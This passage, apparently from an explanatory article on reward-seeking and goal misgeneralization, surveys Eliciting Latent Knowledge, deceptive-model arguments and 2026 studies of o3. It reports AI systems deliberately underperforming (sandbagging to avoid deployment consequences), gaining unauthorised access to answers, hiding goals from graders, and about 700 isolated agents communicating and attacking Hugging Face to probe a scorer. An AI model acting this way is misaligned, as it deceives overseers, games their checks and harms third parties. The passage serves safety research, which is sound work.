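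They then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of attempts. They built a new reward from its preferences and used it for the last third of the mouse's training. They repeated this with different sizes of the corner region where the cheese was placed in training, as in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The new reward improved the mouse's results in fully random mazes for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest improvement for size 4.

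The new reward made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. It was based on attempts in mazes with the cheese moved, but the mouse finished its training in the original mazes, where going to the cheese still meant going to the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory chose this restriction to represent cases where developers can't change the training environment or can't score behaviour in a new one. They describe training directly in the suggested mazes as the straightforward solution when developers can do both.

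## When the proxy is the feedback itself

New training cases count against a proxy when pursuing it scores worse than pursuing the intended goal. They can't count against the goal "do whatever the grader will score highly", where the grader is the person, program or model that scores the system's behaviour. A system that pursues this goal and predicts the grader correctly gets the best available score in every case, including cases added later.

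In CoinRun, for example, levels where the coin has been moved count against the goal "head right" but not against "get reward", because an agent that does whatever brings reward goes to the coin wherever it is.

### When the score and the behaviour disagree

Behaviour can be good or bad, and its score can be high or low:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | both goals favour it | only the intended goal favours it |
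| Bad behaviour | only the score-seeking goal favours it | neither goal favours it |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether it is good or bad. If the grader is always right, the intended goal and the goal of scoring high lead to the same behaviour. When the grader makes a mistake, they lead to different behaviour, and the score-seeking behaviour scores higher. Pursuing the intended goal therefore never earns a higher score than pursuing the score itself.

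More data can make this worse. Suppose a grader is wrong in 1% of cases, in a way that a system could learn to predict, such as preferring confident answers to correct but hesitant ones. A rule that follows the intended goal predicts 99% of the scores, and correcting its mistakes takes an average of

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01=0.081\text{ bits}$$

per case. A rule that also describes the grader's mistakes needs no corrections. If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the compression theory tested by Marty and colleagues predicts that a learner will switch to it after about 12,400 cases. A larger model may also be better at learning what the grader gets wrong. If the mistakes are random, however, no rule can predict them in new cases, and the score-seeking goal gains nothing from them.

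Goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback, so a system that learns a grader's mistakes is not an example of it. But a system could also learn to seek a high score from a grader that was right throughout training. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, a company trains an AI system to write changes to software, and people click a "merge" button to accept the changes they like. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the button. For a long time the best way to do this is to write useful code, but once the system is capable enough, it steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues think the story is quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

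### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a version of this problem for systems that answer questions. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. A model called the predictor receives the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions that lead to a video they like.

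Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor would have to represent this tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the video correctly, but people watching the video wouldn't see the tampering.

Developers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it would also answer truthfully in situations people don't understand.

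This training could produce a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the room. The training could also produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

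| Situation | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | in the room | in the room | in the room |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | in the room | gone | in the room |

If the training data contain only safe diamonds and obvious thefts, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. If the data include a hidden theft, people label it wrongly and training favours the simulator. Greater skill doesn't fix this as it would a mistake about the world, because the simulator may already be predicting people's labels perfectly.

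### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works no matter how the predictor represents the world. They imagine a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it would produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method, so their results identify possible failures without estimating how likely they are.

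The first proposal is to improve the data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since the operator knows which trick they used. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who thinks only of 12, 17 and 90 misses it. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the answer wrong. One that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would get it right but would still miss a trick that no person could understand.

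AI assistants could teach people more about the world, so that the operator could use tricks that even a thorough person would not have found unaided. But training a model to predict something may take much less compute than training assistants to explain it. For example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. If so, the predictor would still use knowledge that the assistants couldn't pass on with a similar amount of compute.

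Developers could also search for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions, and have people adopt it. But that picture might not include familiar concepts such as "diamond", and then people who used it couldn't say whether the diamond was in the room.

Since better data may not be enough, Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might lead training to produce the direct translator when both reporters fit the data.

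| What training penalizes | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | the simulator needs a whole model of a person | translation may become more complex as the predictor grows |
| Computation | the translator can reuse the predictor's work | simulating a person may be cheap for the questions in training |
| Using results that the predictor computes late, such as the video | the translator can stop once it is clear what happened to the diamond | if a thief fakes the video before the theft, what people will believe is clear before what happens to the diamond |
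| Working with many different predictors | the translator fits one predictor, while the simulator needs only a video | a simulator could give nonsense answers whenever it detects a different predictor |
| Inconsistent answers in similar situations | a simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | a simulator could learn to pass people's checks for consistency |

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes penalizing computation as more promising than penalizing complexity, because well-chosen training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method that works in every case is possible.

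For a real system, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as a problem if any reporter described tampering. If a reporter gives an alarming answer that a person wouldn't have given, it probably isn't simulating a person. They warn that this reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or simply for being different. That would be a problem for Lee and colleagues' method, which trains several outputs to give independent answers.

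The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for solutions to the problem. One proposal that received an honourable mention uses pairs of situations with identical videos. The diamond is safe in one, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But this alone would also reward a reporter whose answers depended on some irrelevant hidden detail.

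### How growth could change which reporter is simpler

The counterexample about complexity is relevant to scale because the length of a human simulator depends on how people see the world, not on the size of the predictor. A translator has to connect the predictor's picture of the world with the human one, which may take more work as the predictor's picture becomes more detailed.

Suppose a simulator takes a million bits to describe. An honest translator takes 10,000 bits for a small predictor, and ten times as many for each hundredfold increase in the predictor's size. The translator is then shorter than the simulator until the predictor has grown 10,000-fold, and longer after that. The same simplicity bias would therefore favour the translator in a small model and the simulator in a large one.

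These numbers are invented, and growth might have the opposite effect. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a predictor that uses more and more fundamental physics, and admit that this isn't particularly realistic. A predictor that learned from human writing might represent diamonds much as people do, which would keep translation simple. But it would probably also have a good model of what people believe, because that helps predict what they write. The simulator could use this model instead of building its own, so both reporters would become shorter.

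### The intended model and the deceptive model

A system might also seek a high score to protect some other goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) compares two very capable systems. The intended model does what its designers want. The deceptive model has some other goal, but hides this because its designers would penalise it for acting against their intentions. Both behave the same way in training, even if the grader never makes a mistake.

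The deceptive model seeks the score as a means to another goal, while a different system might seek it for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "instrumental" reward-seeking and the second "terminal". When nobody is grading, a deceptive model no longer has a reason to hide its goal, whereas a terminal reward-seeker has no score to aim for, so its behaviour is hard to predict.

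A staged test exposes a deceptive model only if the model thinks that nobody is watching. Suppose it would gain 1 by misbehaving unnoticed and lose 20 if its developers caught it. If p is its estimate of the chance that they will catch it, misbehaving is worthwhile only when

$$1-p>20p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\tfrac{1}{21}\approx 5\%.$$

It would therefore behave well in any test where it thought this chance was above 5%. A test convincing enough to fool it would be a distinguishing case, but training on it might only teach the model to expect more tests. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that training against bad behaviour in reward-seekers in general may change their beliefs about the grader without changing their goals.

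### Information that the grader lacked

To separate these goals, developers need information that the original grader didn't have. They can get some of it by correcting scores later. Suppose a program scores code by running tests, and a reviewer finds that some of the code passes the tests without doing its job. If developers train on the reviewer's verdicts instead of the original scores, the goal "pass the tests" scores worse than the goal "write code that works".

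The system might then learn to write whatever the reviewer will approve of, a goal that also fits the corrected scores. If the tests are misleading in 1% of cases and the reviewer is wrong in 0.01%, correction makes disagreements between score and quality 100 times rarer but doesn't eliminate them. This could still be a large practical improvement, especially if the reviewer keeps checking the system's work after deployment.

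The other source of information is the inside of the model. Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations, to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. A deceptive model has to represent the fact that its designers would object to its plan, and researchers can look for that representation. Shah and colleagues also suggest having other models help with evaluation, for example in a debate where each model earns a reward for exposing flaws in the other's actions.

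They warn that training might instead produce a model that also deceives the interpretability tools. Even without deception, researchers could misread what they find. In the SmartVault example, they might mistake the part of the network that represents "a person would think the diamond is there" for the part that represents "the diamond is there".

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

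Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. These came from early and late in a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training.

They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task where it had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

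| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions broke the promise less often when the grader rewarded honesty, and the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often in that case, because the leadership then wanted the task finished. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied.

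They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by an average of 33 points. The shift was 86 points in a version that developers had trained to cheat on tests.

As a side effect, reading either set of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise less often, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. None of these versions of o3 had received safety training, so the figures don't show how the released model would behave.

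Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning rather than prompts to change the models' beliefs, because a model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised such a test and wrote the code the user wanted instead of the code the grader was said to prefer. A model that seeks high scores could therefore appear not to seek them when tested.

### Reasoning about scores

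In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described what o3 wrote in its reasoning during the same stage of training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the prompt's scenario. Metagaming became more common on both capability and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

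Later training didn't reliably remove this reasoning. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% by the time OpenAI released the model. In a scenario about falsifying logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for better reasons or had stopped putting its thoughts about grading into words.

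They also report that successful cheating for reward stayed very rare during this part of o3's training. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the transcripts show metagaming at all. But there are similar reports about other developers' models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

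The most serious example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked, not at stealing answers.

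METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, believes the agents could already have cheated successfully. The agents kept looking for another way because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers.

### Why this doesn't settle which goal a model has

The agents' interest in the scorer suggests that they wanted high scores, but wanting high scores only for themselves doesn't explain everything they did. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. METR also found that they generally tended to help their peers. A goal of helping the group score highly might fit better, and so might a habit of persisting with a task by any available means. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.

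A model may also pay attention to scoring as part of pursuing the intended goal, just as a programmer may read a client's tests to find out what the client wants. A comment in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* says that models often find some interpretation on which a bad action is what the developers really wanted. Such an interpretation could be a sincere mistake about the intended goal or an excuse for pursuing another one.

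The experiment with changed beliefs is more informative because it shows whether a model follows the grader or the leadership when they disagree. It still can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, since both lead a model to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek reward on tasks that resemble its training and behave differently in ordinary conversation, so they measure reward-seeking for particular kinds of input.

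Scenarios where a high score would conflict with the model's other goals could help to distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya described one in which the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The released o3 deliberately did badly in 10.8% of samples, apparently in part because of the consequences for its deployment. This looks more like instrumental than terminal reward-seeking. But a terminal reward-seeker could also do badly on purpose if it suspected a test and thought that the real grader rewarded something other than the score in the scenario.
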